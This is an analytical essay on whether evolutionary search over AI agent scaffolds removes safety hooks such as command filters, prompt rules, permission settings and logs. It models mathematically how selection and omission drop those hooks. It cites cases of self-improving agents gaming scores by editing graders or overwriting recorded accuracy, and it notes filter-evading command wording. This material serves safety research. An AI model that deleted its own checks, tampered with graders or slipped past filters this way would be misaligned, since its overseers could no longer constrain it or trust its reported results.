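# Can evolutionary search over agent scaffolds remove its own safety constraints?

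## Agent scaffolds, safety hooks and the search that rewrites them

Evolutionary search over agent scaffolds is a way to improve an AI agent without retraining its language model. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software, instructions and settings that let the model run commands, edit files, call other programs and remember what it did earlier. A search program produces many altered versions of the scaffold, tries each one on a set of test tasks, and builds new versions from the best performers. Developers often put safety measures in the scaffold, such as a filter that stops the agent from deleting files. If the search is allowed to rewrite the filter, it may weaken or delete it. Whether it does depends on what the search can edit, what it measures and which changes the model writing the new versions happens to make.

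### What a scaffold is

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and the control logic includes safety constraints as well as routing and scheduling. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as model + harness and counts even sampling settings as part of the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also lists safety features among the harness's components, including sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) and budget control, and *Self-Harness* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, lists permission policies.

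Changing the scaffold can alter an agent's behaviour even if the weights stay frozen, because the scaffold determines which text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces. The model itself is a function, fixed by its weights, from a text to a probability distribution over continuations. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the scaffold's work into three procedures: one selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history for the model, one carries out its actions and updates the stored state, and one ends the episode. Changing any of these procedures produces a different agent with the same weights.

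The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It passed 71.9% of runs in the coding agent Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build, another coding agent.

A scaffold can also change how safely a model behaves. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to bare models and to the same models inside five scientific agents. They sent each request three times and counted it as successful if any of the three answers was harmful. The success rate for GPT-5.2 was 2% without a scaffold, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The other two agents hardly changed the rate, and GPT-6-Luna became no more compliant in any of the five. Lee and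 colleagues do not know which parts of the scaffolds are responsible.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, hid malicious instructions in the material agents had to work through. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in one scaffold and 12.6% in another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that one model was correct on banking conduct rules 93.6% of the time when a reviewing step checked its work, and 82.1% when it could reach the policy only through a search tool. Another model showed no detectable difference. None of these comparisons tested a search that removes safeguards, but they show that safe behaviour depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a search that changes only the scaffold can still change how safely an agent behaves.

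### One round of the search

Let M be the frozen model, h a scaffold and x₁, …, xₙ the test tasks. Running M inside h on task xᵢ leaves a record τᵢ of everything the agent did. A grader turns that record into a number r(xᵢ, τᵢ), commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score of the scaffold is the average:

S(h) = [r(x₁, τ₁) + … + r(xₙ, τₙ)] / n

An archive A stores earlier scaffolds with their scores and records. One round then goes as follows.

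1. Propose: a language model reads from A and writes k new variants, h₁ to hₖ.
2. Run: the search program runs M inside each variant on the tasks.
3. Score: it computes S(h₁) to S(hₖ).
4. Keep: it adds to A the variants that satisfy a keeping rule, for instance a higher score than the parent's.
5. Repeat with the new archive.

Searches differ in their rules for keeping edits. Zhang and colleagues keep an edit only if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two task sets and lowers it on neither. They use the same model and grader throughout, so they can attribute changes in the results to the scaffold.

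The scaffold enters the formula only through r. Unless the designer adds a measure for it, a safety feature therefore affects selection only through its effect on task results. Some designers do add one. For example, the search in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) minimises security risk as a separate quantity, subject to requirements on usefulness.

Textbook evolutionary algorithms vary candidates at random, but in scaffold search a language model writes the changes, usually after studying what went wrong before. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the proposer is a coding agent that can open the source code, scores and run records of all earlier candidates. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), one frozen model both solves the tasks and edits the scaffold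 it runs on. Such a proposer can respond to the causes of failure. If the records of failed tasks contain the line "command blocked", it can read both that line and the code that printed it.

A child starts as an edited copy of its parent's text and code: prompt wording, tool definitions, control logic, configuration files and, in Xu's system, notes on which edits worked. An unintended edit passes down the lineage, the chain of ancestors behind a variant, as reliably as one that solved a problem, and it stays until a later edit reverses it.

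The search space is the part of the system that the search may rewrite, and designers set its limits quite differently. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) confines edits to an allowlist of scaffold scripts and makes task-specific skills and internal configuration read-only. Xu lets the search edit every file except the execution interface, which calls the model, executes commands and records the run. *Evolution Under Fire* excludes the tools, the benchmark, the grader and the recorded outcomes from the search space.

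### Safety hooks and where they sit

A safety hook is any part of a scaffold meant to limit or reveal unsafe behaviour. Programmers use "hook" more narrowly. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes hooks as shell commands that the program runs at set points, so a check happens whether or not the model would have chosen it. The definition here also includes written rules, flags and logs. These kinds of hook differ in how they work and how easily a search can reach them.

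A hook may be text in a prompt, such as a sentence forbidding the agent to touch the production database. This kind of hook works only if the model follows the text. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, written instructions influence what the model attempts, but only the program controls which actions are carried out. Any search that rewrites prompts can drop the sentence, shorten it or make it less prominent by adding newer advice.

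A safety hook may be code in the workflow, such as a function that inspects each command before it runs. This check applies no matter what the model writes. But a search that can edit the workflow files can delete the function, make its check less strict, or add a second tool that runs commands without calling it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety mechanism built as a component of a self-modifying agent "becomes an optimizable target rather than a fixed substrate".

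Other hooks are settings, such as a sandbox flag, a spending limit or a permission mode. Changing one word in a configuration file switches them off, and people often do this themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The search can change a setting if it can write to the file that holds it. An organisation can prevent that by fixing the value elsewhere. For example, Claude Code has managed settings that override the user's own and can disable the bypass mode.

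Logs and markers let an overseer see what happened, but they do not prevent anything. For example, a tool might print a line each time it runs. A search that can edit the printing code can remove that line, or print it when the tool has not run. The agent solves tasks equally well without the line, so removing it may not change the score.

Finally, a barrier can be placed outside the writable files, where a search over the scaffold cannot edit it. Davidovich and colleagues built one from Linux access controls. Network traffic goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, most of the file system is read-only, and the agent runs as an unprivileged user. Every process the agent starts inherits the same limits. The search can still produce scaffolds that probe for gaps, and a barrier that matches the wording of commands has many. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning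 with "git push" does not catch "git -C . push", and recommends sandboxing for file and network limits that must not depend on wording.

Whether a search can edit a safety hook thus depends partly on which files the designer lets it change, so the same filter may be editable in one system but not in another.

### The command filter

A coding agent can illustrate most of the later argument. Its scaffold contains a short function, stored in the same writable file as the shell tool, that checks each shell command before it runs. The function blocks commands that delete whole directories, overwrite the shared history of a code repository, or download a script and immediately run it.

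Products contain similar filters. Mistral AI's documentation for its coding agent Vibe includes a sample hook that runs a checking script before each shell command. The hook is named deny-rm-rf, after the Unix command for deleting directories. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more elaborate filter, in which a language model judges the riskier actions against more than twenty blocking rules.

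A few of the benchmark tasks need a refused command for a legitimate reason, such as clearing out an old build. There the agent fails, or runs out of time looking for another way. How much a filter costs in practice varies a good deal. Anthropic measured its own on 10,000 real tool calls and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones; a fast first stage, used alone, would have blocked 8.5%. A wrong refusal usually costs the agent one retry. (The full filter also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, so a hook that is present and working may still miss things.)

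*SkillGuard* (2026) reports a 6.5% drop in success on harmless tasks under a permission guard, all of it in one of the three agents tested. With the 15 learned guardrails of *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers counted 129 runs that became safer, 100 of which kept all their harmless work. They also counted 55 runs that lost some harmless work. The barriers of Davidovich and colleagues restrict far more than a command filter does, and the strictest policy lowered the performance of twelve agents by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Assuming a loss of a few tasks in the example is reasonable, though a careful filter might cause none.

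The filter's benefit is harder to see in the scores. Terminal-Bench lets agents run any command inside disposable containers, so a destructive command there harms nobody and doesn't change the score unless it also spoils the task. On a user's machine, the same command could wipe out a week's work. In the example, S(h) counts only passed tasks, so it falls when the filter makes the agent fail a task but leaves out most of the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

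### Four ways to lose a constraint

The search can remove the filter by accident. Suppose the proposer rewrites the shell tool to shorten long outputs, and the new version omits the call to the filter. If the shorter outputs help the agent, the search keeps the new version and the filter is lost. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in stored experience, when an agent summarises a successful strategy and leaves out the conditions that made it safe.

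The filter can also disappear because removing it directly raises the score. A variant without the filter passes the few tasks that the filter used to block, so it scores higher than its parent and survives, whether the proposer deleted the filter on purpose or by mistake. According to Gong and colleagues, an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates.

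Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, calls this objective hacking. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give the example of a large, mostly harmless scaffold change in which two lines overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0. They add that the problem is worse in a search than in a single task because later variants inherit the altered code. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a variant whose perfect safety score on its search tasks was an artifact. It identifies two ways to produce such a score, writing the search tasks into the scaffold and editing the grader.

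If an agent loses its filter because removing it raises the agent's score, the agent does solve more tasks and the score is accurate, so this is not reward hacking. The two problems need different fixes. A grader that nobody can edit or fool would stop reward hacking, but it would still give the variant without the filter a higher score, because the score doesn't measure what the filter is for. The problems overlap when the hook is part of the measurement. For example, deleting a marker that an overseer uses to count violations both removes a hook and falsifies the count.

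An agent can also become less safe while every hook stays in place. The filter may still block the commands on its list, but if the search has rewritten the instructions around the model, or filled its memory with examples of tasks completed regardless of the consequences, the model may comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. This is a realistic worry because Lee, Sriram and Erichson found such differences between scaffolds in their chemistry results, with the weights held fixed. A reviewer who compared the first scaffold with the last would find no deleted or altered checks. Detecting the change requires giving the whole agent harmful requests and counting how many it refuses.

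## How the main search methods propose, score and keep scaffolds

Promptbreeder, GEPA, Meta Agent Search, AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine all repeatedly propose, run, score and keep variants. They differ in how much of the scaffold they can rewrite, from a few sentences of instructions to an agent's whole codebase, and in what a variant must do to be kept. The main experiments with these methods measured task performance and did not track safety hooks, so the remarks below about what would happen to a safety rule or a command filter are inferences from how the algorithms work.

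### Searches that rewrite only prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolve the instructions that a model receives along with a question. Each member of the population usually contains two of these task-prompts and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the model writes the new task-prompt

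P′ = LLM(M + P)

where + joins the two texts. Mutation-prompts evolve in the same way. Given an instruction H, such as "Please summarize and improve the following instruction", the model writes M′ = LLM(H + M). The model's weights and the sequence of calls stay fixed.

The population has 50 members. The program pairs them at random, scores them on 100 questions sampled from the training set, and overwrites the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner. No step checks what a prompt contains. A typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations.

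For each change, the program picks one of nine mutation operators at random. Some of them ignore the existing task-prompt. One, for example, gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new task-prompt. If the old prompt contained a safety rule, this step removes it, even if the rule never lowered the agent's score. Selection may not bring the rule back, because when the score counts only right answers, a prompt can win with none of the original instructions left in it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the search reached 83.9% with a prompt that consisted of the word "SOLUTION".

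*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the weights and control logic unchanged, but it has a language model study what went wrong before changing anything. It works on systems with several modules, each with its own prompt. The program picks a parent from a pool of candidates, chooses one of its modules, and runs the parent on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the module's prompt, the record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt. The program runs the resulting child on the same batch and discards it unless it scores higher than the parent. Otherwise, it adds the child to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

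A candidate can become a parent without having the best average score. The program finds the candidates with the highest score on each validation task, then removes any candidate that another matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the highest score. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this rule improved on the starting prompts by an average of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 points for always picking the candidate with the best average.

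This way of choosing parents could help a variant that has lost a safety rule. Suppose the prompt forbids deleting directories, but two validation tasks require deleting one. A variant without the rule may be the only one to solve those tasks. It can then become a parent even if its average score is mediocre, as long as it first beat its own parent on the small batch.

A rule can also stay in the prompt and stop working. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score reversed, to find prompts that keep the task description but make the model fail. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, from 76% to 10%. The formatting instruction was still in the prompt, but most answers ended with its literal placeholder instead of a number. Finding a safety sentence in an evolved prompt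 therefore does not establish that the model will follow it.

### A fixed meta-agent that writes new agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, widened the search from prompts to code. In their method, Meta Agent Search, a language model called the meta-agent programs other agents. For each new agent, it writes a Python function called "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The function determines the agent's prompts, its use of tools, and the number and order of its model calls. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basic operations such as calling the model. The framework and the meta-agent don't change during the search.

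In each iteration, the meta-agent reads the whole archive, describes an idea for a new agent and then writes the code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is novel. The program runs the agent on validation tasks, and if the code produces errors, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agent then enters the archive with its score, however low. The meta-agent can combine ideas from any earlier designs because the method has no minimum score and no formula for choosing parents. In a run on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, the best agent used a feedback mechanism combining ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12.

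Hu and colleagues list safety among the objectives that such a search could optimise, along with performance, cost and speed. In their experiments, the meta-agent's task is to maximise performance measures such as success rate.

The meta-agent writes a new function each time, so a new agent need not start as a copy of an archived one. If an archived agent contains a command filter, the new agent will have it only if the meta-agent writes it again. A filter in the shared framework would be more durable, as long as the new function has no other way to run commands.

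Showing the meta-agent the whole archive may not even help performance. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared three versions of the method, with three runs of each. The meta-agent saw all earlier designs, only the seven starting designs, or the seven best designs so far. On held-out questions from MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the resulting agents scored 41.2% with the full archive, 51.8% with the starting designs and 53.5% with the best designs. Averaged over four benchmarks, the scores were 52.2%, 55.9% and 55.2%, in the same order. The full archive did worst in both comparisons, but on the four-benchmark average, building on the best designs was no better than starting afresh each time.

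The difference between the last two versions matters more for safety hooks than for scores. The meta-agent can leave out a check in either version, but later agents can inherit the omission only when it builds on the best designs so far, not when it always starts from the same seven designs. El and colleagues also found that agents from the version that builds on the best designs tended to succeed on the same questions, so the search had less variety to draw on.

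### Tree search over workflow code

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also searches over code, but it creates each variant by modifying one parent. Each variant is a workflow, a series of model calls joined by Python code, and the search can change both the prompts and the code. To keep the search manageable, the designers fix the model, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. They also supply operators, such as one that picks the best of several answers and one that tests a program. The search can include or omit an operator but cannot rewrite its built-in prompts.

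AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more effort on promising branches. Each node of the tree is a complete workflow. In each round, the program draws a parent from the workflows with the best scores (the top three, in the published settings) and the blank template that the search started from. Workflow i, with score sᵢ, has the probability

P(i) = m/n + (1 − m) · exp[c(sᵢ − s_max)] / Σⱼ exp[c(sⱼ − s_max)]

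where n is the number of workflows in the draw and s_max is the highest score among them. The constant c sets how strongly the score counts, and m is the share of the probability that all candidates split evenly. The main text gives m = 0.2 and c = 0.4, while the appendix has the two values the other way round. Either way, every workflow in the draw keeps some chance of becoming the parent, including the blank template.

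Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes a single change to the parent. It receives a list of earlier changes to that parent, noting whether each one helped, and logs of wrong answers. Under its instructions, it may "add, modify, or delete nodes, parameters, or prompts" and should remove prompts that the workflow does not use. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and records the average score. Poor workflows stay in the records, but only workflows ranked among the best can become parents. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the leading workflows stop changing.

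With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3% over six benchmarks. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, below the 72.8% from a single direct call to the model.

In round 5 of one run on GSM8K, AFlow added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the change counted as a failure. The step reviewed the quality of answers, but AFlow would treat a safety check the same way if it lowered the score. A designer could supply the command filter as an operator, which would protect the prompts inside it, but the search could still build a workflow that never calls that operator. Whenever the search returns to the blank template, it starts without any check that earlier rounds added.

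### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate meta-agent. The system starts with one coding agent, and each new agent comes from an older one that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that a change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead. Earlier systems, such as the Self-Taught Optimizer, had also experimented with agents that modify their own scaffolds.

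The agent can edit its whole Python codebase, including its tools, prompts and workflow. It cannot change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, although the later HyperAgents work makes the improvement procedure editable too. The first agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. The shell tool's description includes an instruction to avoid commands with very long output. Any descendant could drop this instruction because it is in an editable file.

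To propose a change, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and a record of a task the parent failed, then describes one improvement as a software issue. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements the improvement in its own code. The prompt for o1 contains instructions to plan an improvement to the agent's general coding ability and to avoid fixes for one particular repository, but nothing about keeping safety checks.

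The program chooses parents by score and by how many working children they already have. Let αᵢ be the score of agent i as a fraction and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The weight of the agent is

wᵢ = sᵢhᵢ, with sᵢ = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(αᵢ − α₀))] and hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and its probability of selection is pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ. The constants are λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5, and agents with a perfect score are not eligible. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks (0.047). The formula thus favours good agents that the search has not yet explored much, and it never rules out a weak one. Small differences in score still count. At around 50%, a gain of two percentage points raises the weight by about 10%, which could be enough to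 favour a variant that has lost a costly filter.

Testing is expensive, so the program does it in stages. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects.

1. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code.
2. Agents that pass attempt 50 more.
3. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

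The first 60 tasks come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so most agents qualify as parents based on a fairly narrow sample of work.

To enter the archive, a variant must compile and still be able to edit a codebase, and the program discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents had this ability. An agent that scores lower than its parent can still enter, and the best agent's ancestry includes two such agents, at iterations 4 and 56.

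This admission test preserves the ability to edit code, which the search needs to continue, but it does not protect any safety property. A variant that has lost its command filter still compiles and edits files, so it passes. The test can also reject a variant because of its safety check, if the filter is so strict that it blocks ordinary edits.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues rely on other safeguards, running the agents in a sandbox with strict time limits and monitoring changes to the code. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, although the system gamed its score in a separate experiment.

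In these 2025 experiments, 80 iterations raised the agent's score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full version of Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the smaller set of Polyglot tasks used in the comparisons below, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

Two ablations, which each removed one part of the method, show where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents did not improve the agent making the changes. The best scores were 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. In the second, the program kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and the scores reached only 23.0% and 14.0%. In a further test, the program kept the archive but always modified the best agent, and the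 scores reached 39.7% and 30.0%.

An archive lets the search reuse an agent that still has its filter as a parent, even after later agents have lost theirs. A search without an archive can't do this because it follows a single line of descent. But the user normally takes the agent with the highest score, and the method does not ensure that this agent comes from a branch that kept the filter.

An evolved scaffold can also be used with a model that wasn't part of the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. If the search removed any safety constraints from the scaffold, they will also be missing when it is reused with another model.

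### What newer systems have changed

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changed how the search chooses parents. They argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system, which builds on the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade:

estimated potential = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

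The program then chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a plausible success rate given the clade's results so far, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. After each result, the program also decides whether to test an existing agent on one more task or create a new one, so new agents no longer get a fixed block of tasks.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this system improved from 40% to 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 40% to 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in computation is clearer, since this system used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In support of their main argument, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that their estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best later result in an agent's branch, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimate.

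The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule could help a missing filter spread. Successful descendants raise an agent's chance of being chosen again, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine each working child lowers it. If an early agent loses its filter and its descendants do well, for whatever reason, the Huxley-Gödel Machine will put more search effort into a branch without the filter.

Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent can open the files of all earlier candidates, leaves even more decisions to the proposer. It has no rule for choosing parents, and the only check before scoring is that the new scaffold has the right interface. Each scaffold is a single Python file containing the logic for prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations.

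In a text-classification experiment by Lee, Nair and colleagues, the proposer produced much more accurate scaffolds when it had the full, raw run records of earlier candidates. Median accuracy was 50.0% with those records, compared with 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores and 34.9% when it also had written summaries. The full records would also show a proposer that the filter had blocked a command.

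A short instruction file lists the files the proposer may modify. Unless file permissions enforce this limit, it is only a written rule. *HERO* (2026), which reruns Meta-Harness on four benchmarks with GPT-5 as the proposer, keeps the evaluation examples and correct answers inaccessible during the search and makes the diagnostic tools read-only. It also returns the original scaffold if no candidate scores higher, a fallback that would preserve the original hooks only in that case.

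Other systems reorganise the search. *HierFlow* (2026) splits a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search over code for each one. Each search starts from a direct attempt and keeps the highest-scoring workflow that runs, so a check would have to remain through many separate searches. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses one model to both solve tasks and edit the scaffold, with no outside proposer. The model may also repair the code that evaluates its work. Its weights change too, so any change in behaviour could come from the model as well as the scaffold.

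### Which hooks each method could rewrite

The table shows which kinds of safety hook each search could rewrite if a designer put them in the scaffold. The command filter belongs in the column for workflow code. The table leaves out barriers outside the scaffold, such as the sandbox around the Darwin Gödel Machine, because none of the seven methods is meant to edit them.

| Method | Rule in a prompt | Check in workflow code | Setting | Log or marker |
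|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Yes | No | No | Only if a prompt asks the model to write it |
| GEPA | Yes | No | No | Only if a prompt asks the model to write it |
| Meta Agent Search | Yes | Yes, except in the shared framework | Only if the new function sets it | Only if the new function writes it |
| AFlow | Yes, except prompts built into operators | Yes, and it can leave out an operator | Not the model, temperature or output format | Only if the workflow code writes it |
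| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is in the agent's codebase | Yes, if the agent's code writes it |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is in the agent's codebase | Yes, if the agent's code writes it |
| Meta-Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is in the scaffold file | Yes, if the scaffold file writes it |

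## When selection removes a constraint and when it keeps it

Whether a search removes a safety hook it can rewrite depends mainly on how often the proposer leaves the hook out of new variants and how the hook affects the score. A hook that lowers the score tends to disappear, and one that raises it tends to stay. A hook that doesn't affect the score lasts until a rewrite happens to omit it. A small model with invented rates illustrates how quickly these things could happen, though real searches are messier.

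### A simple model

Suppose that every variant in a large population either has the command filter or lacks it. In each round, the search replaces the whole population with rewritten copies, and higher-scoring variants leave more copies. Let q be the share of variants with the filter and m the probability that a rewrite drops it. Let s be the advantage of lacking it, so that a variant without the filter leaves 1 + s copies for every copy left by an otherwise identical variant that has it. Rewrites never restore a lost filter. The share in the next round is then

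q′ = q(1 − m) / [1 + s(1 − q)]

The factor 1 − m accounts for omissions, and the denominator is the average number of copies per variant.

The advantage s depends on c, the amount by which the filter changes the score, and on how the search chooses parents. The selection formula in *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives one way to convert c into s. If an agent solves 40% of tasks with the filter and 42% without it, c is −2 points, and losing the filter raises the agent's selection weight from 0.269 to 0.310, an advantage of 15%. At success rates of 20% and 22%, the advantage is 21%.

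When the filter lowers the score, selection favors variants without it. If we ignore new omissions, the ratio of variants without the filter to variants with it grows by a factor of 1 + s per round, where s is the advantage of lacking the filter. Starting from a 1% share, variants without the filter reach half the population after ln 99 / ln(1 + s) rounds, which is about 94 rounds with a 5% advantage, 33 with 15% and 25 with 20%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would take longer to change the make-up of its archive, because it adds agents a few at a time and doesn't discard the old ones.

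If the filter has no effect on the score, s is zero and only omissions matter. After n rewrites, the share that still has the filter is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a 1% chance of omitting the filter, 61% of variants still have it after 50 rewrites. With a 5% chance, half have lost it after 14 rewrites and only 8% have it after 50. A strict rule for keeping variants slows this loss. When a child must score higher than its parent, a rewrite that only drops a filter with no effect on the score needs luck to survive, but it doesn't when the child only has to match its parent.

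Omission and selection also reinforce each other. Suppose every variant starts with the filter and m is 2%. Omission alone takes about 34 rounds to remove the filter from half the variants. If variants without the filter have a 5% advantage, this takes about 22 rounds, because selection multiplies the variants that lose the filter through omission.

A command filter could also raise the score, for example by stopping the agent from deleting files it still needs. Selection then acts against variants without the filter, but it doesn't eliminate them, because rewrites keep omitting it. Their share settles at about m divided by their disadvantage. If m is 2% and the disadvantage is 10%, about a fifth of variants lack the filter at any time, so a user could still receive one. Selection also protects only the rules that help on the benchmark. If a rule against deleting directories saves some tasks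 but a rule against running downloaded scripts saves none, a rewrite could drop the download rule without lowering the score.

### Small costs and noisy scores

The search program compares measured scores, which depend partly on luck. Take the agent that solves 40% of tasks with the filter and its twin that solves 42% without it. On 60 tasks, the expected difference between them is about one task, but chance typically shifts the difference by about five. If all runs are independent, the probability that the twin scores higher is approximately

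Φ(|c| / √[2p(1 − p)/N])

where p is the success rate, N is the number of tasks and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Splitting ties evenly gives these figures for a cost of 2 points:

| Tasks per variant | Comparisons that favour the twin without the filter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 54% |
| 60 | 59% |
| 200 | 66% |
| 500 | 74% |
| 3,250 | 95% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on 10, 60 or 200 tasks, so a score drop of this size is hard to detect in any one comparison. Larger drops are much easier to detect. An agent whose filter lowered its score by 10 points would lose about 87% of comparisons on 60 tasks.

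The independence assumption probably exaggerates the noise, because the twins attempt the same tasks, many of which both would always solve or both would always fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the noise directly by running coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and some variation remained even at temperature 0, which in theory should remove it. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, which is typical of their results, the twin without the filter would win about 83% of comparisons on 500 tasks, rather than 74%, which is still far from certain.

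Other edits in the same variant also hide how much the filter lowers the score. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that a typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. The changes in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. He estimated that noise accounted for at most 3.3 points of this and that the edits' real effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If an edit drawn from this spread, with an average effect of zero, also removed a filter that lowers the score by 2 points, the child would outscore its parent about 61% of the time. Perfectly accurate scores would raise this only to 62%, because the rest of the edit usually changes the score by more than the filter does.

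Noise in the scores delays the removal of a filter that lowers them, but does not prevent it. Promptbreeder pairs its variants at random and overwrites each loser with a copy of the winner. In a search like this with perfectly accurate scores, variants without the filter always beat variants with it, and grow from 1% of a large population to half of it in about 7 rounds. If noise reduces their win rate to 59%, they need about 28 rounds. The small advantage still adds up because it applies in every round and across many pairs.

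Luck matters most when only one variant lacks the filter. In a population of 50, with no further omissions, its descendants take over with probability

(1 − r) / (1 − r⁵⁰), where r = (1 − w)/w

and w is its chance of winning a comparison. For w = 0.59 this is about 30%, compared with 2% if the filter had no effect on the score. So about 70% of the time the search loses the "better" variant by chance. But the proposer can omit the filter again later, and each new omission has the same 30% chance of spreading. On average, it takes between three and four omissions for one to succeed.

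More careful measurement makes a search more likely to remove a filter that lowers task performance. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a search that admits a child if its total gain is positive and its losses on tasks the parent solved stay within a small tolerance. The search then tests the child again before letting it influence later rounds, so that a lucky score cannot redirect the search. This is sensible if the aim is better performance, but if the filter does make the agent fail tasks, repeated testing favors removing it more reliably. The limit on losses protects the filter only if some of the tasks the parent solved depend on it.

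### How a free filter can hitchhike out

Selection can remove a filter that has no effect on the score if the rewrite that omits it also contains an improvement. Suppose the rewritten shell tool from the earlier example omits the filter but raises the score from 40% to 50% by shortening long outputs. The program scores the variant as a whole, not each change separately. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, the variant's weight rises by 86%. In the model, this increase takes such variants from 1% of the population to half in about seven rounds.

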